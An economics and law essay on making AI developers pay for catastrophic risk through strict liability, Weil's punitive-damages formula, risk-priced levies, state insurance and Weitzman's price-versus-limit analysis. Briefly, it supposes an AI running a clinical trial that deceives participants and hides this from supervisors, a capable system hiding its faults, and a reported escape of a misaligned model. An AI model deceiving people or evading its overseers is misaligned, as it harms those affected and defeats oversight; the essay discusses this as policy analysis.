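Van der Merwe and colleagues gave liability a supporting role. Weil would put it at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps. His main reason is that regulation requires more knowledge from the government than liability does. To write a good rule, regulators must estimate the danger, then work out which precautions would reduce it and what each would cost. A liable developer has to answer the same questions, but it has more expertise and loses money if it answers them badly.

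He also argues that rules can require only the precautions that somebody has already discovered. Suppose an unknown technique would cost $1 million and cut the accident risk in the table to 2%. No regulator can require it, and no court would call a developer negligent for failing to use it. But finding it would cut a strictly liable developer's total expected cost from $6 million to $3 million. This may be Weil's best argument, given how much about AI safety remains unsolved. The incentive is weaker when rivals can copy the discovery, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he accepts that developers will therefore underinvest in safety research even if they pay for the harm they cause.

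Weil answers the objection that courts develop doctrine too slowly by arguing that legislatures can announce strict liability before any accident. Developers would respond to the prospect of paying damages, so the policy could work even if no court ever awarded them. Because some developers are too optimistic about their own systems, he would also make insurance compulsory, which gives a more cautious company, the insurer, a say in the release.

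He rejects one precedent that van der Merwe and colleagues suggested, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, he says, so regulators can write rules that prevent much of the danger. Nobody can yet write such rules for the most capable AI systems, so he wants their developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

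Weil leaves some problems to regulators. He accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference, and adds that a developer may be unable to protect its models from theft by a foreign government. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI rushed out a dangerous system in response, no court would hold Meta liable. On AXRP he supports some safety rules, provided the law expressly preserves liability for developers who comply with them.

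### Charging a catastrophe to a smaller accident

Ordinary damages cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the money earlier. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

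His standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. Some of the participants fall ill and sue. The deception comes to light through a harm the company can pay for, but the company could not have been sure beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way.

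In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm, at the time of the developer's decision, from catastrophes too large to pay for. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's actual loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely this type of accident is related to the catastrophe. *E*<sub>P</sub> is the percentage by which catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm by 1%, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that figure across all payable harms.

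Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. There is only one type of payable accident, so the last fraction equals 1. If the accident happens and one plaintiff bears the whole loss, the formula gives

*S* = $10 million × ($100 million / $1 million) = $1 billion.

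Including the $100 million in compensation, the developer pays $1.1 billion. Before release, it had a 1% chance of paying this sum, so its expected cost was $11 million. That equals the total expected harm, so the developer has the right incentive even though nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe.

The result depends on using the *expected* payable harm for *C*<sub>T</sub>. Weil defines it that way but later writes in the same post that juries need only estimate how much payable harm the system has actually done. In this example, that harm is $100 million, which would cut the punitive award to $10 million. The developer would then expect to pay 1% of $110 million, or $1.1 million, a tenth of what it should pay.

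Weil's figures for the clinical trial contain a similar slip. He supposes that 100 participants lose $100,000 each and that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. He would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in all. This is the right sum only if the injuries were certain to happen. If they had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total punitive award would have to be $20 billion.

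### Small accidents as a guide to large ones

The scheme works only if the precautions that prevent accidents whose damages the developer can pay also make catastrophe less likely, which is why Weil's formula includes the last fraction. Suppose the 1% accident risk consists of a 0.5% chance that the system deceives people and a 0.5% chance of a billing fault, each costing $100 million. Preventing deception reduces the catastrophic risk in proportion, while fixing the billing fault does not affect it. *E*<sub>P</sub> is therefore 1 for deception and 0 for the billing fault, with an average of 0.5. The formula assigns $2 billion in punitive damages to an accident caused by deception and none to a billing fault, so the developer has no reason to treat the fault as a sign of something worse.

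A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. The formula partly discourages this. If a patch halves the chance of the $100 million accident but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, *C*<sub>T</sub> falls by half and the punitive award doubles to $2 billion. The expected punitive payment remains $10 million, and the developer saves only $500,000 in expected compensation. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save the developer $5 million.

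The protection fails if the developer can eliminate small accidents. The developer then expects to pay nothing, while society still bears $10 million of expected harm. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this failure mode. It seems most likely with a very capable system, which might hide its faults until it could do serious damage.

Even if a system causes a few small accidents, punitive damages may not cover the risk of a catastrophe. In the main example, the system is 10,000 times as likely to cause the accident as the catastrophe, so punitive damages of $1 billion per accident are enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 such "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, the damages for each accident would have to cover a tenth of the catastrophe's harm, or $1 trillion in this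 example, which no company could pay. If warning shots are that rare, he says, a licensing system like the one for medicines may have to back up liability.

Weil sees no strong reason to expect either failure. But there is almost no evidence to settle the matter, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and counted the accidents that came before it.

### Remote probabilities in court

The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which no one can measure directly. In the example, the punitive award could be $10 billion if the jury accepts one expert's estimate of one in 100,000, or $100 million if it accepts another's estimate of one in 10 million.

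Weil answers that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, including a regulator's choice of how strict to be. A jury makes its estimate later, when a particular system has failed in a particular way. The comparison is fair, but the jury's advantage is limited because the award must reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision. The jury cannot raise its estimate of the probability just because an accident happened. The accident can help only by revealing something the developer had reason to suspect.

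On AXRP, Weil adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This holds for large, risk-neutral companies that expect several cases. A small developer facing a single verdict might care more about the chance of ruin than about the average.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that raises damages for each dangerous feature on a checklist, which would make awards more predictable. Weil objects that many of the features are matters of degree, and that counting them is only a loose guide to the risk the developer took. He would rather have researchers develop evaluations that estimate whether a system could cause a given kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to try.

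### American limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. Weil conceded on AXRP that courts are unlikely to drop this requirement on their own. Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not follow them.

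The Constitution also limits punitive damages, mainly under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). A couple had sued their insurer for handling a claim in bad faith, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award by six votes to three. It refused to set a fixed maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but said that few awards well above single-digit ratios would survive, and that the limit might be as low as 1 to 1 where compensation is already substantial.

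The example above has a ratio of 10 to 1, and $100 million is substantial. If a court allowed only 1 to 1, the developer would pay $200 million after an accident. Its expected cost would be $2 million, compared with $11 million of expected harm. In Weil's clinical trial, the $2 billion award on $10 million of losses has a ratio of 200 to 1.

The ratio in his formula, averaged over all payable harms, equals the expected catastrophic harm divided by the expected payable harm. It is therefore highest for systems whose expected harm is mostly catastrophic, where ordinary damages deter least.

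The reasoning in *State Farm* is as much a problem for Weil's proposal as the numbers. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly by saying that the insurer's misconduct would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the couple suffered, and it barred courts from punishing a company for other people's hypothetical claims. The award Weil proposes would rest almost entirely on harm that other people could have suffered but didn't. The Court lets judges consider potential as well as actual harm, but only potential harm to the plaintiff.

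Weil thinks a statute could help because it would warn developers of the awards in advance, and fair notice is one of the Supreme Court's concerns. But the Court also requires awards to be reasonable and proportionate to the plaintiff's harm, and notice alone would not meet that requirement. His proposal needs a new law and probably a more receptive Court.

### Liability law in December 2026

Europe has come closer to strict liability for AI than the United States. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU recently corrected. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it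 into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress.

The directive is stricter than negligence, but the victim must still show that the product was defective, not only that it caused harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. It can also order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form.

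A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. This defence could excuse AI developers from liability for the undiscovered dangers that Weil most wants them to look for. Member states may depart from it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, but later withdrew it. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, alongside the new product rules. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that victims can still bring claims under national law that do not depend on a defect.

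Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a service or a product, which would make product liability apply. Even if it is a product, product liability would not cover many harms from systems that a company uses internally and never sells. He notes that there has already been a first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company and causing mischief outside it.

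Legislators have concentrated on chatbots. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights for minors, and Michigan's included punitive damages. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers under federal law on product liability principles, but it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

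The lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists, filed up to January 2026, mostly have the same focus. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, and the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases over harm to teenagers. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Another suit, filed that December, alleges that a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. These cases will help establish what courts expect of developers, but the harms are small enough that the companies can pay the damages, and none of the new laws or bills adopts Weil's charge for catastrophic risk.

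By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models, provided the developers are certified by private bodies under government oversight. Certification would be voluntary. The protection could encourage developers to submit to inspection, but it would weaken their incentive to prevent misuse beyond what the certifier requires.

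## The case for levies priced by risk

Weil's charge for catastrophic risk depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a court willing to award very large damages. A levy depends on neither, because before a system is released, the state estimates the harm it may do to outsiders and charges the developer for it.

Under Pigou's rule, the charge for one more unit of an activity should equal the expected harm that unit does to others. The charge excludes harm to the developer because the developer already takes it into account. In the running example, a release could cause other people $90 billion in losses, so the developer should pay $900 million for each percentage point of risk.

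### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

A developer can often pay the expected loss from a catastrophe even when it could not pay for the catastrophe itself. The earlier example of punitive damages included a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for which the developer would owe $1 billion under Weil's formula after a smaller accident. A levy would charge the expected loss, $10 million, before release. The developer would pay it even if its system never caused a smaller accident, a case where punitive damages fail completely.

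If the risk were much higher, such as a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, the levy would be $500 billion, and no developer could afford to release the system. That seems sensible, since few systems could be worth such a risk.

A levy also rewards improvements that a pass-fail rule does not. If the developer in the earlier example bought the $300 million safeguard, which the 1% ban gave it no reason to do, an accurate levy would fall from $810 million to $90 million. The developer would also save $80 million on its own expected losses, so the safeguard would be worth $800 million to it, the same as its value to society. A system with a 1.2% risk and a gain of $2 billion could go ahead under the levy, as it should, but the ban would stop it.

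### A charge that follows the damage

Weitzman held that either a tax or a limit could work better, because officials rarely know what it would cost a company to cut back a harmful activity. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that this is true only if the tax has a single fixed rate, and that a tax whose rate can rise with the damage is better than a limit.

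Suppose a developer could offer a powerful biology tool to up to four groups of customers. The first group adds $10 million of expected external harm, the second $20 million, the third $30 million and the fourth $40 million. Each group is worth either $35 million or $15 million to the developer. Officials think the two values are equally likely, and only the developer knows which is right.

| Rule | If each group is worth $35 million | If each group is worth $15 million | Average net benefit |
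|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of two groups | Two groups, net $40 million | Two groups, net $0 | $20 million |
| Flat charge of $25 million a group | Four groups, net $40 million | No groups, net $0 | $20 million |
| Charge equal to each group's harm | Three groups, net $45 million | One group, net $5 million | $25 million |

No other limit or flat charge would do better than $20 million. The rising charge does better because it lets the developer use what it knows about the value of its customers. A developer with valuable customers pays for the third group and stops before the fourth, while one with less valuable customers stops after the first.

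The general argument is that a limit amounts to a tax schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount beyond it. A state that can choose any schedule could choose that one, so the best schedule can't do worse than a limit. Kaplow and Shavell add that the state needs to know only how harm rises to set the tax, whereas to choose the best limit it would also need to know the probability of each level of control costs.

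Officials may be unsure about the harm as well. Kaplow and Shavell show that the state should then set the charge equal to the expected harm. The developer will take too much risk if the harm turns out worse than expected, but on average the charge still works better than a limit set with the same knowledge.

AI fits several of the argument's conditions poorly. The state must be able to observe what it taxes, which is easy when it only has to count groups of customers. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that harm is unrelated to the cost of controlling it. That assumption suits pollution, because a pollutant's effect on the body has little to do with the price of a filter. But a more capable AI system is probably both more dangerous and more expensive to restrain. Kaplow and Shavell say that the best tax schedule would then differ somewhat but would still be better than a limit.

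When several companies contribute to the same harm, the right charge for each depends on what the others do. Kaplow and Shavell expect that companies will learn to predict the charge, or that the state will correct it from one period to the next. Neither would help much if one mistaken release could do permanent damage. Kaplow and Shavell also leave out administrative costs and politics, which matter for a levy that officials would have to recalculate for every system.

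### The state as insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) is the most developed proposal for pricing catastrophic AI risk. The government would indemnify developers, promising to cover losses they could never pay themselves, in return for a fee that rises with the risk. Developers would have to join the scheme above a threshold of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and each training run would incur its own fee. Trout recognizes that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

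The state would cover only the harm that private insurers can't. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a companion paper on the nuclear industry, Trout (2024) argues for clear liability and compulsory private insurance, with state schemes only for strictly uninsurable risks. He does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers it covers. Trout would reward their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how the others will answer. An opinion earns a higher score if it is more common than the panel predicted. If 40% of experts say that a system's risk is above 1%, but the panel predicted that only 25% would, that answer scores the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The opposite answer scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. People tend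 to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each expects the panel to underestimate how common their honest answer is. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

The method assumes that experts care only about their scores, but a developer also cares about its fee. If the state charged 90% of expected harm in the $100 billion example and averaged the answers of 100 experts, a developer among them could cut its own fee by $36 million by saying 1% when it believed 5%. The reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. The state could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, but the developer's rivals might still exaggerate the risk. No reward for honesty can correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

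Trout would use some of the revenue to support safety research through Quadratic Financing, a system of matching grants that favours projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the state pays $12 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, the state adds nothing. The method is meant to fund research that helps every developer, which both Trout and Weil expect developers to underfund.

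Trout prefers his scheme to Weil's punitive damages. He argues that it makes better use of private information and makes it clearer to developers which risks they must reduce to pay less. A jury would set damages only after an accident. By then it would know how the system had failed, but the developer could no longer change its decision to release the system.

### Later proposals and the problem of price

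Trout's later work is more cautious about the state's role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a well-designed government scheme to a Pigouvian tax but warns that a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. If the state covered catastrophes for a flat fee of $100 million, a developer with a 5% risk would pay the same as one with a 0.1% risk.

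*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to cover the largest AI risks, including a government backstop and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so each member would have a reason to object to another's recklessness. The paper also suggests using performance tests to help set ordinary insurance premiums, because AI changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide. Many of the contributors work in insurance, and Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

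Nobody has yet shown how to calculate a fee for the risk of a catastrophe. On his MATS page, which describes projects for trainee researchers, Cristian Trout calls predicting losses well enough to charge for risk "the critical challenge" in designing a good government backstop.

### Taxes with other purposes

Most AI taxes that politicians now propose would not price the risk of catastrophe. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three purposes of AI taxes: discouraging harm, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes that technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers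 use.

Such taxes may be good policy, but they give developers little reason to make a dangerous model safer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses a proposed tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centers. A developer would owe $5.2 million for a training run that used 100 million kilowatt-hours, whether it produced a translation tool or a model that could help design weapons. Bornstein and Bedi themselves want tradable permits for computation, to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Taxes on tokens, the pieces of text that models generate, similarly encourage users to generate less text.

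One of their suggestions does concern safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This resembles liability with the money collected in advance. But if the developer could lose only the deposit, a $1 billion deposit would add $50 million to the expected cost of releasing a system with a 5% risk, compared with the $4.5 billion levy in the running example.

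A risk levy could share one political advantage with revenue taxes. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. But the Senate's rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and opponents might argue that a levy meant mainly to prevent dangerous releases is such a measure.

### What a simple levy leaves out

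The main theoretical objection comes from Shavell, one of the economists who defended taxes against limits. His *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) assumes that the state can tax how much of an activity a company does but can't measure everything that makes the activity dangerous. The best available tax then equals the average harm per unit, so companies with safe operations do too little and those with dangerous operations do too much.

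Suppose two developers each offer an AI system. For each developer, another thousand customers are worth $10 million at first, and this value falls steadily to zero at 10,000 customers. One system does $2 million of expected harm per thousand customers and the other does $6 million. Ideally, the safer system would have 8,000 customers and the more dangerous one 4,000. If the levy doesn't vary with risk and both developers pay $4 million per thousand customers, each serves 6,000, and society loses $2 million per developer compared with the ideal.

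Liability distinguishes between the two systems without any official estimate, because the developer of the more dangerous system pays for more harm. But if victims sue with probability *p*, both developers serve too many customers, and the average loss is $10 million × (1 − *p*)². This is smaller than the average loss under the levy if *p* is above about 55%. If the harms from the two systems were closer, at $3.5 million and $4.5 million, *p* would have to be above about 88%.

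Shavell leaves limited assets out of this model, but the same arithmetic covers them. If every accident led to a lawsuit but developers could pay only 40% of the damages, the effect would be the same as a *p* of 40%, and the levy would do better in both cases. His objection is therefore weakest for catastrophes, where developers could pay only a small part of the loss.

It is stronger when developers can take precautions that the levy doesn't measure. In Shavell's second model, they take none. If officials charged for training compute alone, buying the $300 million safeguard would not reduce the levy, so the developer would again go without it. The levy would still limit the amount of activity.

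Shavell suggests that taxes suit air pollution because each unit of a pollutant does similar harm and victims can seldom prove where it came from. He expects liability to work better for oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger depends on details such as the strength of a hull. His longer article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, uses this reasoning to help explain why governments rarely tax harmful activities other than pollution.

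### Weil's comparison with carbon

Weil thinks liability suits AI better than a tax does. A tax suits carbon dioxide because the climate risk from another ton is relatively clear and it is extremely hard to trace a particular loss to a particular emission. With AI, he thinks it is much less clear how much a laboratory's action adds to the overall risk, but victims will more often be able to trace harm to a particular system and its developer.

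Yet his own proposals need similar estimates. The punitive damages depend on the expected harm from catastrophe, and the compulsory insurance requires insurers to price a system before its developer deploys it. The main difference is that insurers would set the price and, unlike officials, would lose money if they set it too low.

A levy could also do some good with imperfect estimates. In the running example, officials who estimated every risk at half its true level still brought the developer's cutoff down to about 1.8%. But this holds only if they underestimate the risks of all systems by a similar proportion. If they mistake dangerous systems for safe ones, the levy will steer developers toward the wrong projects.

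### Evidence from underground fuel tanks

American gas stations provide a rare test of replacing a flat fee with a price based on risk. They store fuel in underground tanks that can corrode and contaminate drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up very similar funds. State funds typically charged about $100 per tank each year, however old or leak-prone the tank was, and met most of their costs from fuel taxes.

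By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance. Private premiums depended on risk. In 2004, one large insurer's basic annual price ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. Better leak detection lowered the price by 10%, and a previous leak raised it by 10 to 20%.

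*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compares leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Michigan's average annual leak rate fell from 6.51 per 100 facilities before 1995 to 2.56 afterwards, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's pre-1995 rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

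Closures alone do not explain Michigan's result, since a similar share of gas stations closed in Illinois. Among stations that stayed open throughout, the leak rate fell by 4.57 per 100 in Michigan, 2.55 in Illinois and 2.20 in Indiana. The Michigan stations also removed more of their oldest tanks.

Only one state changed its policy, so something else in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Michigan also began with more old tanks, so a 1998 federal deadline for protecting tanks against corrosion may have helped it more. Private insurance could have made owners less willing to report leaks, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because routine inspections and site tests would probably expose a hidden leak, and the fine was $11,000 a day.

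In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also find that insurance reduced leaks, and explain why it did better than other policies. Small companies could escape fines by going bankrupt, and regulators lacked the resources to check every station's precautions. They could more easily check whether a station had insurance.

These findings support Shavell's objection but also suggest an answer to it. Under the flat fee, which did not vary with a tank's risk, owners did less to prevent leaks. A price based on a few measurable features, such as the tank's age and construction, appears to have changed their behaviour, even though it could not reflect every precaution.

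The answer to Weil is weaker because no one has records of AI catastrophes comparable to those of leaks. The Environmental Protection Agency could estimate from 2006 data that about 12,000 new leaks occurred each year in the United States, and engineers understand how steel corrodes. A levy on AI catastrophes would rest on expert judgment and tests that nobody has checked against actual losses.

The fuel tank case also gives reason to doubt that a government would charge the right price. Private insurers charged for risk, while the state funds did not, and more than thirty states still ran such funds in 2009. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin, Kunreuther and White that owners and legislators tended to see cleanup money as an entitlement. AI developers would have far more money than gas stations to lobby for a low, uniform fee. Trout's list of projects for MATS includes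 a comparison with a simpler alternative, in which the government insures developers without trying to price their risk and requires security measures instead.

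## How steeply damage rises

A government that doubts it can price risk correctly could set a limit instead, but it may also misjudge the limit. It therefore needs to know which mistake would harm society more. Economists usually compare the two with a formula that Weitzman derived in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

Weitzman wrote that economists vaguely preferred prices and other people preferred direct limits, but that theory supported neither preference. He pointed out that companies almost never use internal prices to direct their own divisions. Ford and General Motors had tried it about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. AI developers also manage risk internally with thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2, rather than with charges.

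### From a mistake about costs to a formula

Let *q* be the amount of safety or restraint, here the number of months a developer tests a system before release. The state can require ten months of testing, or it can charge the developer for every month short of 24. Officials expect that after ten months, testing will cost the developer $30 million a month in staff, computing and lost sales, rising by $2 million with each further month. They also expect that another month of testing at that point would spare outsiders $30 million of harm. If they are right, ten months is the best amount, and a charge of $30 million a month would lead the developer to test for that long, just as a requirement would.

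Suppose the monthly cost turns out to be $4 million higher or lower than officials expected, with equal probability, and only the developer finds out in time. The developer tests for ten months either way under the requirement. Under the charge, it tests until another month would cost more than the $30 million it saves, so it stops after eight months if costs are high and after twelve if they are low.

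In the high-cost case, the monthly cost rises from $30 million at eight months to $34 million at ten, so skipping those two months saves $64 million. Society's loss from skipping them depends on how quickly the benefit of testing changes. The table compares the charge with the requirement, in millions of dollars.

| Monthly benefit of testing | High costs: 8 months | Low costs: 12 months | Average advantage of the charge |
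|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Saves 64, gives up 60 | Spends 56, gains 60 | +4 |
| Falls by 1 each month | Saves 64, gives up 62 | Spends 56, gains 58 | +2 |
| Falls by 10 each month | Saves 64, gives up 80 | Spends 56, gains 40 | −16 |

Weitzman's formula covers all three rows of the table. It uses the slope of marginal benefit, *B''* (0, −1 or −10, depending on the row); the slope of marginal cost, *C''* (2); and the variance of officials' error about marginal cost, *s*² (4² = 16).

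1. If marginal cost is higher than expected by an amount *a*, the developer cuts testing by *a*/*C''*. Here that is 4/2, or two months.
2. The cost of the skipped months exceeds the charge by *a* at the planned level and by nothing at the level the developer chooses, so by *a*/2 on average. If the benefit is constant, society gains *a*/2 × *a*/*C''*, or *a*²/(2*C''*). Here that is 4.
3. If the benefit is not constant, the skipped months were worth more than the charge, by half of −*B''* × *a*/*C''* on average. Society loses −*B''a*²/(2*C''*²).
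4. If costs are lower than expected, the developer does more testing instead of less, and the same two sums apply. Averaging over all possible errors turns *a*² into *s*².

The advantage of a price over a quantity is therefore

*s*²/(2*C''*) + *s*²*B''*/(2*C''*²) = *s*²(*B''* + *C''*)/(2*C''*²).

With *B''* at −1, this is 16 × 1/8, or +2. With *B''* at −10, it is 16 × (−8)/8, or −16.

The charge does better than the requirement when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep. A larger error widens the difference between them but doesn't change which is better. If *s* doubled to 8, the two results would be +8 and −64. Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would bring in the cheapest operators, but it might attract far too many planes or too few, which would be a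 disaster for the rescue.

With these costs, the charge can gain at most $4 million, but its losses grow without bound as marginal benefit steepens. Weitzman suspected that a price would be a very bad choice in many more situations than a limit would.

### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

The formula includes officials' error about costs but not their error about benefits, even though the harm from AI is probably more uncertain than the costs. Error about benefits is left out because the developer responds to its own costs and to the charge, not to harm that falls on others. Suppose each month of testing is worth $5 million more to outsiders than officials believed. Both the charge and the requirement are then too lenient. Under the charge, society loses an extra $10 million when the developer stops two months early and gains an extra $10 million when it continues two months longer.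 These cancel out, so the mistake costs the same on average under both instruments. Better estimates of the harm would improve either instrument, but they would help officials choose between them only by revealing the slope.

The cancelling fails if costs and benefits move together. Suppose another month of testing is worth $1 million more than expected whenever it costs $4 million more, and $1 million less whenever it costs $4 million less. Under a charge, the developer then cuts back when testing is most valuable. Weitzman shows in a footnote that the charge's advantage falls by the covariance of the two errors divided by *C''*. Here the covariance is 4 and *C''* is 2, so the advantage falls by 2, and the +2 in the middle row of the table becomes zero. If costs were high when benefits were low, the charge's advantage would grow instead.

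The danger of AI and the cost of restraining it may well be correlated in the way that favours limits. If both rise with capability, officials who underestimate a system's capability will underestimate both. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, say that nobody has shown such a correlation to matter in practice, but the work they reviewed mostly concerns pollution.

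Weitzman found that limits also compare better with charges when officials don't know how strongly producers will respond to a price. If the developer is equally likely to respond twice as strongly as expected or not at all, the charge's advantage in the middle row again falls from 2 to zero. A government that has never charged for AI risk would know little about how strongly developers would respond.

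### Months, compute or customers

For air pollution, *q* is the amount of smoke kept out of the air. AI has no such obvious unit. Besides months of testing, *q* could stand for computing power left unused, customers turned away or how well a model is secured. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both use training compute as a proxy for capability and risk, so compute has the most legal support of these options.

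The slope depends on which harm officials are considering and which unit they use. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad financial advice, another thousand customers probably add about as much harm as the previous thousand. Marginal benefit is then nearly flat, and the formula favours a tax. But harm could rise steeply with a model's ability to help design a pathogen, because the model may be useless to an attacker below some level of skill, while slightly more skill may let the attacker succeed.

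Weitzman's examples of such kinks are the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's attack. Securing a model's files resembles the defence example, because protection that almost keeps a thief out may be worth little more than no protection.

A jump in capability need not produce a jump in harm, however. Someone still has to obtain the model, want to misuse it and complete the other steps needed to cause harm, so harm may rise more gradually than capability. The danger levels that companies define do not prove that harm jumps at those points, because a company can draw a line anywhere on a continuous scale. The slope may also change over time. Weitzman expected the benefit curves for industrial materials to flatten in the long run as users found substitutes, and software patches or vaccines might similarly flatten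 the damage curves for some harms from AI.

### A cliff in the damage

The formula treats both curves as straight lines near the target, so it cannot describe a sudden jump in damage. A variation on the testing example, with invented numbers, includes such a jump. Costs are the same as before, and each month of testing prevents $30 million of ordinary harm to outsiders. But if the developer tests for less than nine of the target ten months, it misses a flaw that causes a large additional loss.

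Without the cliff, the $30 million charge does $4 million better than the fixed requirement. With the cliff, the developer stops at eight months half the time and causes the additional loss. The average added damage is half of that loss, so the charge does worse than the requirement if the loss is above $8 million.

Officials could respond by raising the charge $2 million, to $32 million. The developer would then test for nine months when costs were high and thirteen when they were low, and would never go over the cliff. It would test somewhat too long on average, but the charge would still be $3 million better than the requirement. A cliff alone therefore does not justify a fixed limit, because a slightly higher charge can provide a margin of safety.

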